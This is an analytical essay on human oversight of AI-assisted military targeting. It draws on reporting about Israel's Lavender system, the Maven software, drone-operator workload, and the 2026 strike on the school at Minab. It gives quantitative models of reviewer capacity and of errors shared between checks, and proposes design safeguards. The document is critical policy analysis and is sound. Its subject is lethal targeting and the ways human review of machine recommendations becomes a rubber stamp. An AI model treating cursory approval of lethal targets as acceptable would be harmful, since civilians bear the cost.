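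The claim about 20-second approvals comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They said the army decided after 7 October to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. Analysts had previously built a case against each of a few dozen senior commanders, but at its peak Lavender marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found 90% correct. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining why it had picked someone. One senior officer, identified as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, went through dozens a day, and checked only that the target was a man, which he could tell from a voice. He thought he added nothing apart from a stamp of approval.

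This kind of check can catch only the women on the list. If 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and 20 of those belong to women, an analyst who does the check perfectly will remove the 20 women and still approve the 80 men. The officers gave examples of typical errors, many of which would have involved men: police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

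The 10% error rate is also less reliable than it seems. Several hundred names can give an error rate to within a few percentage points, but only for the list as it stood that day. B. said officers lowered the score needed for an attack when they ran short of targets, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police and civil defence staff. Errors were probably more common then. The sample also tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, a boundary one source called vague. It couldn't show whether they would be at home when the bomb fell, and the officers said that sometimes they weren't.

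B. said that superiors kept demanding more targets. In 2023, an officer in the army's target-production centre had told +972 that staff felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

Some of the officers defended the arrangement. One said an analyst's time was worth spending on a senior commander but not on a junior militant. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may well be right about grieving soldiers. But that is a stronger reason to let a program propose the names than to drop the review, because an analyst who can only stop strikes can't use the review to take revenge.

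The Israel Defense Forces reject this account. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, said it was not a list of operatives eligible for attack, and denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. According to a longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians. The IDF also says analysts may not rely on either program alone.

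Much of the conflict arises because one account describes the rules and the other describes what people did, and both could be accurate. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law site Opinio Juris, finds the accounts at least partly consistent and treats the review after the machine's first look as the real issue. But the accounts can't both be right about whether Lavender estimated who was a militant, and here the evidence favours the reporters. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the signals unit's AI centre described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, with a threshold for attack. The Post's sources independently described Lavender's scores.

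The Post's investigation also suggests that checking varied more than the 20-second figure implies. It describes a target centre where about 300 soldiers worked around the clock and vetting a nomination took from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army cut the human-derived intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. Some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. One person familiar with the work thought halving it was acceptable in a war, but objected that sometimes "they cut all the work".

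Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, conclude from the Post's article that the early reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. They make the point in a footnote and leave the wider controversy aside. The Post's figures contradict any claim that every review took seconds, but not B.'s account of his own work, because checking only that someone is male hardly takes three minutes. +972's sources also blamed a policy set by commanders, so the two accounts agree on that point.

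Both sides accept that Israel used the two programs and that its procedures required people to approve targets. Two news organisations found that the army relaxed its checks early in the war, and that at times analysts checked only the target's sex. Their sources are anonymous and may overlap, so this evidence is strong but not proof. It remains disputed how common the 20-second check was, how long the practice lasted, whether the 37,000 names were ever a list for attack, and how many deaths resulted. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza: Israeli Military's Digital Tools Risk Civilian Harm* reports that it was not possible to document when and where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy.

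The reported staff numbers help test whether the army had too few people. If the 300 soldiers worked in three equal shifts and spent 70% of their time on Lavender's 37,000 names, they could have given each name ten minutes in under four days, or an hour in about three weeks. Five hours each would have taken more than three months. This estimate is crude, because many of the soldiers had other work and the list kept changing. A shortage of people could explain why the army stopped applying its old standard to every name, but it doesn't easily explain 20-second checks. Those look more like a choice, which is how they were described by the officer who didn't want to spend manpower on junior militants.

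Estimates of civilian harm became less thorough in a similar way. A soldier told the Post that his unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza with a simple formula. Analysts counted the phones connected to a nearby mast and divided by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result suggested a building was no more than a quarter full, the software showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. The method missed children without phones and people whose phone batteries were flat. The soldier said that calling residents to ask if they were home would have been more accurate but much slower.

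### The 20 people who replaced 2,000

American accounts of targeting software tend to present a small staff as an achievement. The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters built for rapid deployment, developed a decision-support system called Maven through a series of exercises. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many consider the most efficient in American history.

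Probasco doesn't say what the 2,000 people did, so nobody can tell from her comparison how much checking was lost when they were no longer needed. Some of their work was surely worth automating. She describes firing without the software as a manual process with room for error at every stage, from collecting data to seeking permission. A clerk who retypes coordinates can get them wrong, but people in such jobs also check the target, even if their job descriptions don't mention it. The clerk might notice that the coordinates are in a lake, and an officer who phones a neighbouring unit for a routine clearance might learn that the unit has just moved.

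Before cutting a staff this far, a designer could list the old jobs and, for each one, the errors its holder could notice and who would notice them now. In the exercises, soldiers practise finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, filtering out the unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. A designer would probably protect the filtering because it is plainly a check, but an incidental check like the clerk's is much easier to lose.

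The comparison is also between exercises, in which units fired at practice targets, and a war, in which a wrong approval could kill someone. The two numbers may also cover different groups, since the 20 are people in the cell and the 2,000 seem to include staff who supported it. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco for a different claim, a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately rather than in staff.

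Army leaders hope eventually to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Twenty people who only reviewed decisions, and were busy 70% of the time, would have 50 seconds for each one. Ten-minute reviews at that rate would require about 240 people on duty. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the goal as helping "a commander" process that many. A commander who had to approve each decision personally would have 3.6 seconds. Many dismissals could be quick, leaving more time for the other decisions. But a general in the corps told C4ISRNET that a "target pass" now takes less than a minute, which leaves too little time for most telephone calls.

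### One person, many drones

An operator who supervises several drones has the same problem, except that the drones also need steering. Robotics researchers use the term *fan-out* for the number of vehicles one person can manage. To estimate it, they add the time a vehicle can be left alone to the time it then needs from the operator, and divide the sum by the time it needs. If a drone can fly unattended for 18 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the fan-out is ten. Ten such drones would keep an operator busy all the time, while seven would take up 70% of the operator's time. If identifying a target properly takes five minutes instead of two, an operator who is busy 70% of the time could handle only three.

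Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested the limit in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). They had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, redirecting them in flight to urgent new targets while dealing with other tasks. Those with 16 missiles performed significantly worse on three measures and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers handling 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. They also suggested that performance starts to fall once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time, the same share as in the staffing example.

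In later experiments for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which ended in 2021, one person directed a swarm of more than 100 air and ground robots. Julie Adams and colleagues studied the operators' workload and found that it exceeded their threshold for overload only for short periods. But the operator gave orders to groups of robots, such as to surround a building, and didn't have to judge whether each person or vehicle the robots found was a lawful target.

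The number of vehicles a person can control therefore measures how much steering they can do, and it can greatly overstate how many targets they can check. If each of 100 drones found one possible target an hour and each target took two minutes to examine, the swarm would need about five reviewers as well as its operator. The load would also be uneven. If 30 drones each found a target at the same moment, five reviewers would need 12 minutes to check them all, and the last drone might not have enough battery to wait that long. Whether it then attacks or flies on depends on what its designers chose for it to do when no reviewer responds.

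Ukraine has strong reasons to want fewer operators per drone. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes front-line units at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength and a brigade that reportedly lost up to 70% of its drone operators in one week. By the end of 2025, drones accounted for more than 80% of the enemy targets Ukraine destroyed, according to officials. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to take drone operators off the battlefield, first by letting them work from anywhere in the country and eventually by making the drones fully autonomous.

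The number of drones per person has been more modest in the field. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on a Ukrainian unit that used software from a company called Swarmer, usually to fly three drones together. The mission needed a crew of three instead of nine. That is a large reduction in crew for an army this short of people, but one drone per person is far below the ratios in the American trials.

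Ukraine's other staffing problem is reviewing drone footage. A program called Avengers analyses footage from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which people then validate. The Cipher Brief article warns that exhausted analysts may end up approving them without properly checking. Yet spending ten minutes on each would take about 50 people working 40 hours a week, which a national army can supply. Many sightings may also be repeats of the same vehicle, or may never lead to an attack. The difficulty is more likely to be timing, because sightings bunch together in the sectors and hours of heaviest fighting, when few people are free to review them and a tank may move before anyone does.

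Ukraine no longer requires a person to approve each intercept in drone defence. Its Octopus interceptor can find and destroy incoming Russian drones on its own. The Cipher Brief article supports this and recommends keeping individual approval for slower decisions with higher stakes. The division seems sensible as long as the interceptor meets only uncrewed aircraft, because a mistake would then usually destroy only a machine. Someone still has to make sure no helicopter is in the same airspace.

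### Reducing the load

A unit can cap the rate of nominations at what its reviewers can handle, though some real targets will then go unattacked. Ten people doing ten-minute reviews can manage about 42 an hour, and if three of them are away the cap should drop to 29. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and a 20-second glance at each nomination catches ten of the errors, the force attacks 900 real targets and 90 wrong ones. Under a cap of 500, with a ten-minute review that catches six errors in ten and mistakenly stops one correct nomination in 20, it attacks about 430 real targets and 20 wrong ones. With the cap, the force avoids 70 wrongful attacks and forgoes about 470 legitimate ones. Most people would judge that differently depending on whether the 470 were rocket launchers ready to fire or junior militants asleep at home with their families.

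A cap also needs protection from the commanders it restrains, because they will be under pressure to raise it. The officers who lowered Lavender's threshold on slow days treated the air force's capacity to attack as a quota that analysts had to fill.

Sorting by risk lets reviewers spend more time on the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 daily nominations are military vehicles in open country and 200 are buildings in towns. Spending two minutes on each vehicle and 30 on each building would need eight people on duty, compared with ten if every nomination got ten minutes, and each building would get three times as much attention. But if software does the sorting, an error in its data can lead to a dangerous case getting only a quick review. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school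 at Minab in Iran stood inside a military compound until a wall appeared at some point between 2013 and 2016. A sorter using an old map might class such a building as an obvious military target. Giving a random one in 20 of the quick cases a full review would expose some such errors and, in this example, take about one more reviewer.

The choice of which strikes get careful checks also has to reflect the risk to civilians. The Israeli officers who reserved careful checks for senior commanders sorted targets by military importance. Two of them said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, although the IDF denies making such judgements by category. If the two officers are right, the strikes that got the least careful review had little military value and could kill a whole family.

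Adding reviewers is the simplest remedy, and it preserves both the pace and the review time, but trained analysts are scarce. The Post's sources said Israel's signals intelligence unit had cut Arabic specialists while the share of its staff in engineering and technical jobs doubled to 60% over a decade. Extra reviewers may also catch fewer errors than their number suggests. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors will together catch 84% if they work independently, but only about 60% if the second sees the first one's approval and goes along with it. A commander who must personally approve 1,000 strikes a day still has only 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping, however many analysts have checked them beforehand.

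Narrowing the mission reduces the number of nominations. A headquarters might look only for rocket launchers and command posts, or only for senior commanders, as Israel did in earlier wars when it attacked people in their homes. Its analysts could then return to building a case against each person. Narrowing the mission has military and political drawbacks. Junior militants who survive at home can fight the next day, and a government whose citizens have just suffered a massacre may not accept leaving them alone. An engineer or a duty officer can't decide to narrow the mission, so the people who set the war's aims also largely determine how much time anyone has to check a name.

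## Giving the check its own information

Even reviewers with plenty of time need information that could show them a target is wrong. An analyst who spends an hour on a ten-year-old file mostly learns what the site was ten years ago. This seems to have happened with a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school's compound on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders had reportedly all handled the target beforehand, relying on an old record that listed it as a military site.

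### How a school became a target

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 the school had its own entrance and a fence between it and the neighbouring base, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The fullest account of what followed is a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry agreed that the site was openly operating as a school.

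An American intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that the building came up for review several times without anyone correcting the database. The central system for targeting data, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. When planners began choosing targets for the war, the main record still listed the school as an IRGC facility.

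The planners hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and IRGC naval sites were among the main targets. The New Indian Express reports that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the operation, which left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets.

They did much of this work in the Maven Smart System, the software that had let the XVIII Airborne Corps run targeting exercises with about 20 people. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders. Users can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose the weapons.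 Bloomberg's sources said it reduced hours of work to minutes.

The Minab site still had its old classification when it went into Maven, which recommended it as a target for the first day. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, legal advisers and commanders then reviewed it, and they reportedly remained highly confident that it was military. No specialist in civilian harm looked at the site, and the rules didn't require one to.

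Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. In *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, DeCamp (2026) quotes the most detailed count, which the general prosecutor in Minab gave in early April. It lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Amnesty International also gives 156. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed, and Democratic lawmakers cited "a reported 175" in a letter that the Office of Representative Crow (2026) published. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. Livingstone cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168, so some reports may have confused the number of children with the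 total.

### How much of this is known

Most of the story comes from unnamed officials describing an inquiry that the Pentagon hasn't published. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, while CNN relied on three people for its main claims. The two outlets' sources may overlap.

The Pentagon announced the inquiry in March and gave it to an officer from outside Central Command, the headquarters that ran the strike. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the findings reached Central Command in April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carried a Bloomberg report that officials considered the inquiry nearly complete, but that advisers to Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections.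 A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing. The report had apparently not appeared by early December. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completion, but this may achieve little as long as the Pentagon maintains that the work is unfinished.

There is also no second official account to compare with the first. The Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the imagery and other intelligence about a notable strike, but Cohen reports that nobody had ordered that review by early July. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace the review.

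The leaked findings aren't entirely consistent. Bloomberg's sources say the reviewers were confident that the site was military. CNN's sources say the target-development platform displayed alerts that old records needed re-verification, and that senior commanders set the alerts aside for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the reviewers never saw the alerts, or had seen so many that they stopped paying attention. Officials also have reasons to blame another office for the failure.

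The New York Times reported that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite imagery that didn't show the school. But imagery of that age would date from early 2019, when the walls and the football pitch had been there for some time. Either the staff used an older image than reported, or the image did show signs of a school and nobody recognised them. A newer image would have solved the problem of outdated imagery, but staff might still have missed the signs.

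The central claim is better supported. Bloomberg, CNN and the Los Angeles Times all report that the main record was out of date and that a correction was stored in a separate system. President Trump has conceded that old intelligence may have been responsible, although his administration hasn't publicly accepted that American forces carried out the strike.

### Who was supposed to notice?

Some military personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Bloomberg's sources, though it is unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and denied that any evidence pointed to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts said the government was primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users' understanding of such tools often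 comes to differ from what the contract says.

If these accounts are right, some Central Command staff were relying on the software for a check that the company had left to them. This is compensation framing in reverse, because they assumed that the machine would make up for errors in human records. No report suggests that anyone tested this assumption, just as nobody had tested the Army's assumption about Patriot crews.

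Former officials tend to blame people and data more than software. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Semafor's sources also blamed humans. The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) calls Minab "yet another preventable tragedy", this time involving AI, and compares it with American strikes in Afghanistan on a medical facility in 2015 and on misidentified civilians in 2021.

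They are probably right that the software didn't select the school through an error of its own. The record was wrong years before anyone entered it into Maven, and the available reporting doesn't show that an AI system made the decision to attack. But Bloomberg's sources complain of overreliance on AI, and people can rely too much on software even if it does everything its contract requires. Someone who gets a target file in minutes has fewer occasions to open a recent photograph than someone who spends hours assembling the file by hand, and a screen that draws on 150 inputs may look more thorough than it is.

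### The arithmetic of shared error

At least five groups of people could have questioned the Minab target. This gave less protection than it might seem to, because a mistake in a record that everyone uses can get past all of them together. With two checks, the chance that an error gets through is:

> chance that both checks miss = c + (1 − c) × m1 × m2

Here c is the share of errors that neither check can detect because they are hidden in the source both use. The numbers m1 and m2 are each check's chance of missing an error it could have detected.

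Suppose each check misses one detectable error in ten. If no errors are hidden in a common source, c is zero and both checks miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of errors. If 30% are hidden there, c is 0.3 and both checks miss 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 30.7%. On a list with 100 wrong targets, that means about 31 wrong strikes instead of one.

A third reviewer who also misses one detectable error in ten makes a large difference in the first case and hardly any in the second:

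| Errors hidden in the common source | Missed by two checks | Missed by three checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 6% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 30% | 30.7% | 30.1% |

More careful reviewers don't help much either. With 30% of errors hidden, halving the miss rate of both original checks lowers the share of errors that get through only from 30.7% to 30.2%. Giving the third reviewer a separate source in which the hidden errors are visible lowers it to about 6%, even if that reviewer misses one error in five, twice the original rate of the other two.

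Exercises can also make reviewers look better than they are. If an exercise includes only errors that reviewers could detect, each check will catch 90% of them. In real use, with 30% of errors hidden from reviewers, each check would catch 63% of all errors.

The formula is crude, because real errors can be partly hidden and reviewers may share habits as well as data. Two imagery analysts who trained on the same course might both mistake a school playground for a parade ground. The 30% figure is invented, and c is hard to estimate for a real system because it depends on errors nobody has found. A unit could roughly estimate c by re-examining a random sample of its targets with fresh evidence and counting the mistakes its ordinary reviewers could not have seen.

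### A source outside the machine's data

A designer can reduce c by giving at least one reviewer evidence that the software didn't use. Such evidence was easy to get for Minab. Semafor describes a fair amount of public information about the school, as well as satellite images that showed the new walls and entrance. But people working from the old information had little reason to doubt it unless they compared old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

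Human Rights Watch (2026) lists the use of multiple intelligence sources among the improvements American forces had made to protect civilians. But multiple sources can repeat the same original information. Suppose a target file contains a map label, an analyst's summary and a threat assessment, all of which call a building a naval facility. If all three classifications came from the same database, the file has only one source for that claim. The two Patriot batteries near Karbala may have had this problem in 2003, when each seemed to confirm the other's report of a missile. The reviewer therefore needs to see where the information in each item originally came from.

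The outside source also has to be relevant to whether the target is lawful. An early Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the school might still have been affiliated with the IRGC's navy. A reviewer who consulted a property register might therefore have found the IRGC's name and felt reassured. But whether the building was a lawful target depended on its use, and a photograph of the playground was better evidence of that.

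Targeting experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times hope that connecting the databases will reduce mistakes like this one. Connecting them probably would have helped at Minab, because someone preparing the target might then have seen the note from 2019. But once every database feeds into Maven, every reviewer may end up looking at Maven, and an error in how it combines records could reach all of them. The Pentagon could connect the databases and still have one reviewer start elsewhere, for example with a new image and a public map.

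Outside sources can mislead too. Iran could label a barracks as a school on a public map. A conflict between the map and the target record is therefore a reason to hold the strike and look again, but it doesn't by itself show what the building is.

### Dates that have consequences

A target file should show the age of its evidence as well as when it was last edited and reviewed. A clerk may have edited a record last month, an analyst may have reviewed it last year, and the photograph behind it may be from 2013. If the screen shows only the latest edit, the record will look current. The building at Minab reportedly went through several reviews, so a recent review date would have been misleading. The reviewer most needs to know when somebody last had evidence of what the site was used for.

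Showing the date isn't enough, if CNN's account is right. Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that the alerts were built into the target-development platform. One source said of the intelligence, "It was obviously old info," but commanders approved strikes anyway. A warning that people can freely dismiss works like a veto in an air-defence battery, because the strike goes ahead unless somebody acts to stop it. An expiry date would reverse that default. Once the evidence passed a certain age, the target would drop off the list until somebody rechecked the evidence or a named commander recorded a reason for using it as it was.

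Expiry could block a large part of the target list at the start of a war. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was reportedly more than ten years old, and a commander who found half the targets blocked would be tempted to restore them all with one order. The software could refuse bulk overrides, but it would be better to check the targets earlier. Laurie Blank, a special counsel at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that haste is harder to justify for targets planned in advance than for those that appear during combat, especially in an operation that a government launches by choice.

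The order in which staff refresh old records also matters. According to Aydogan, they updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed ones until later. This order makes sense for hitting targets, because a missile launcher may have moved while a building will still be at the same coordinates. But it protects civilians poorly, because a building that hasn't moved may now be full of children. A record of a two-storey building beside a residential area should probably expire much sooner than a record of a runway, which may be good enough for years.

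### An owner for each record

The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 wrote them down, but for more than six years nobody who could change the target record acted on the note. Responsibility was spread across several organisations. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both MIDB and MARS. Central Command created the strike coordinates from the agency's outdated information, according to two sources in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Palantir supplied the software but disclaimed responsibility for the data. When reporters asked the agency about the strike, a spokesperson referred them to the Pentagon.

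Each target record therefore needs an owner, which should be a specific post rather than a named person because analysts change jobs. The holder would receive every note about the site and have a set time to correct the record or explain why the note was wrong. A note from 2019 would then have had a designated recipient, even if the analyst wrote it in the wrong system. Each owner also needs few enough records to look after properly, because otherwise naming an owner only identifies whom to blame for errors.

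Someone has to be responsible for the checks as well as the data. Before a system goes into use, its designer could ask each party who or what would detect that a building on the list had become a school. At Central Command, some users would apparently have said Maven, while Palantir would have said the government, so asking would have quickly revealed the gap. The contract and the user training should then give the same answer, because users who have never read the contract will otherwise guess what the software does.

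The Decoder describes another check that no one is clearly responsible for: target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. American doctrine includes it but makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether anyone started the process for Minab. If vetting were compulsory for targets planned in advance, any decision to skip it would at least be on record.

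### A separate review team

The Pentagon had been building a group of reviewers who started from different information. Its civilian-harm teams advised on the civilian surroundings of possible targets before an attack and assessed the harm afterwards. The lawmakers' letter describes the teams' job as knowing where schools and gymnasiums are and how people in an area live, including when they gather for events such as weddings.

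A targeteer needs to know whether a site is military and how to hit it, while a civilian-harm adviser needs to know who is there. The adviser's question matters even when the target is correctly identified. According to the letter, the Washington Post reported that on 1 September 2026 American aircraft aimed six weapons at a communications complex in the Iranian town of Kuhestak and that one missed. Five civilians died at a wedding in a nearby home. The Pentagon hasn't acknowledged responsibility. A reviewer who checked only whether the complex was military would have had no reason to object, but one who knew about the wedding might have suggested waiting until it was over.

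About 200 people once worked on civilian harm across the department, including about 30 at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had required. Hegseth cut the total by around 90%. NDTV reports that fewer than 20 remained, and that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. The lawmakers say the centre now has seven staff. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that Central Command later refilled a few of its posts.

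The old team might have saved the school, since its task was to find schools and this one was easy to find, but officials told Bloomberg only that a review could have reduced the risk. The team's review was never compulsory, and the list was long. Ten advisers working eight hours a day would have needed about six days to spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets, and the whole list had to be ready in a matter of days. At the same pace, they could have reviewed 200 buildings in towns in a little over a day, but one adviser would have needed more than 12 days.

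The team would also have needed its own evidence. An adviser who opens the same target record and the same old photograph is independent only on the organisation chart. Even with a fresh photograph, a reviewer who already knows that four colleagues have approved the target may mistake a playground for a parade ground. One precaution is to give the reviewer the coordinates and a recent image without the target's classification, and ask what the place appears to be. Someone else then compares the reviewer's written answer with the record. Because military bases also have football pitches, this will produce some false alarms, which someone will need time to resolve.

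### Asking Maven to check itself

Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly changed Maven so that it can "re-review underlying intelligence", look for anything that would disqualify a target, and flag mistakes that people may have missed. Some of Central Command's staff had thought it already did something close to this.

The feature's usefulness depends on what it can read. If it has access to the system that held the 2019 note, it could compare the note with the IRGC classification and flag the conflict. A computer can do this for every target on the list overnight, which no civilian-harm team could. The feature could also flag every record whose newest photograph is more than two years old, although CNN's account suggests that the Pentagon already had alerts for old records.

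The feature is much weaker when the records are wrong but agree with one another. If the classification, the summary and the photograph all predate the school, there is no inconsistency to find. In the formula, re-reading the same intelligence adds another check without reducing c. Reducing c requires new evidence, such as the automated comparison with Google Maps that the Los Angeles Times described, which would send anomalies to a person for review. Palantir could presumably add that, but the Pentagon would have to decide which outside sources count and who is responsible when they conflict with the target record.

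Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published a test of the new feature, so outsiders don't know how many bad records it catches or how many good ones it flags by mistake. Earlier experience gives little reason to assume that the feature works. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early military AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the AI reduced civilian harm.

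The feature could also make the original misunderstanding worse. Staff expected Maven to catch stale intelligence, although its maker says that wasn't its purpose, and they will be more confident that it does now that the product includes a re-review. An analyst who sees no flag on a target may conclude that the software searched for a school and found none, when it may only have reread the same file that omitted the school. The screen should list which sources the software compared and the date of the newest one, so that the analyst can tell what remains unchecked.

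## Training supervisors to judge the machine's advice

An analyst who has a recent photograph and a public map may not open them, because the software is usually right. Knowing when to look further takes *calibrated trust*, which means relying on a machine about as much as its reliability in that situation warrants. A Patriot operator with calibrated trust might accept the computer's label for a track falling steeply from a great height, as ballistic missiles do, but question its label for a lone track descending towards a friendly air base. Armed forces tend to assume that training produces this judgement, and a little experimental evidence suggests that it might.

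### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. A course director had emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, offering volunteers a bonus worth 0.1% of the course marks. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians from an earlier survey in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

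Each participant decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The two types differed in the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Everyone began with five untimed practice rounds and was told after each one whether they were right. Ten test rounds followed, five easier and five harder, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In the harder rounds the picture could hide one feature completely, so nobody could confirm the answer by looking.

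After answering, participants usually received advice and could then keep or change their answer. The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and the advice was either right or wrong. The researchers randomly assigned the eight resulting conditions. In a ninth condition, participants heard that their team couldn't reach them, and they couldn't change their answer.

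In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model, which predicts rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

The two pairs of figures differ because they have different denominators. The lower pair appears to count every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. The model uses only the rounds with wrong advice, about half of the total. Cadets made 20 of these errors in 516 rounds. If about 258 of those rounds had wrong advice, the error rate is 7.8%. Civilians made 143 errors in 1,592 rounds, or about 18% of the roughly 796 with wrong advice. The higher pair is more useful to a commander, who needs to know how often a supervisor will follow the machine when it is wrong.

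Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it hadn't. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Civilians hardly responded to either factor. The summary tables in the same paper give overall switching rates about twice as high, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact levels. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust. Asking about an adviser's testing is a good habit, but the well-tested adviser in this experiment was wrong as often as the other one, so the result shows that cadets noticed a description, not that they could recognise bad advice.

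### Was training the cause?

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching on military technology and AI may explain the cadets' better results, but they say they can't prove it. Several other explanations are possible.

The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians. Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so the average civilian had barely learned to tell the aircraft apart. Taking advice is fairly sensible for someone who is guessing. The groups still differed in the model that adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

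The civilians took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI chatbots became widely used in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that most people still know little about AI. But civilians in 2025 might have been warier because they had seen a chatbot make things up.

The groups differed in other ways too. All the cadets attended one selective American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians. The model adjusted for sex and age but apparently not for country. Cadets also scored higher on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, averaging 0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If AI education had protected them, people with higher scores should have resisted wrong advice better, but the model showed no such effect. With only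 20 cadet errors to analyse, though, the analysis could easily have missed one. A stronger test would give the training to a random half of a group of cadets and compare the two halves.

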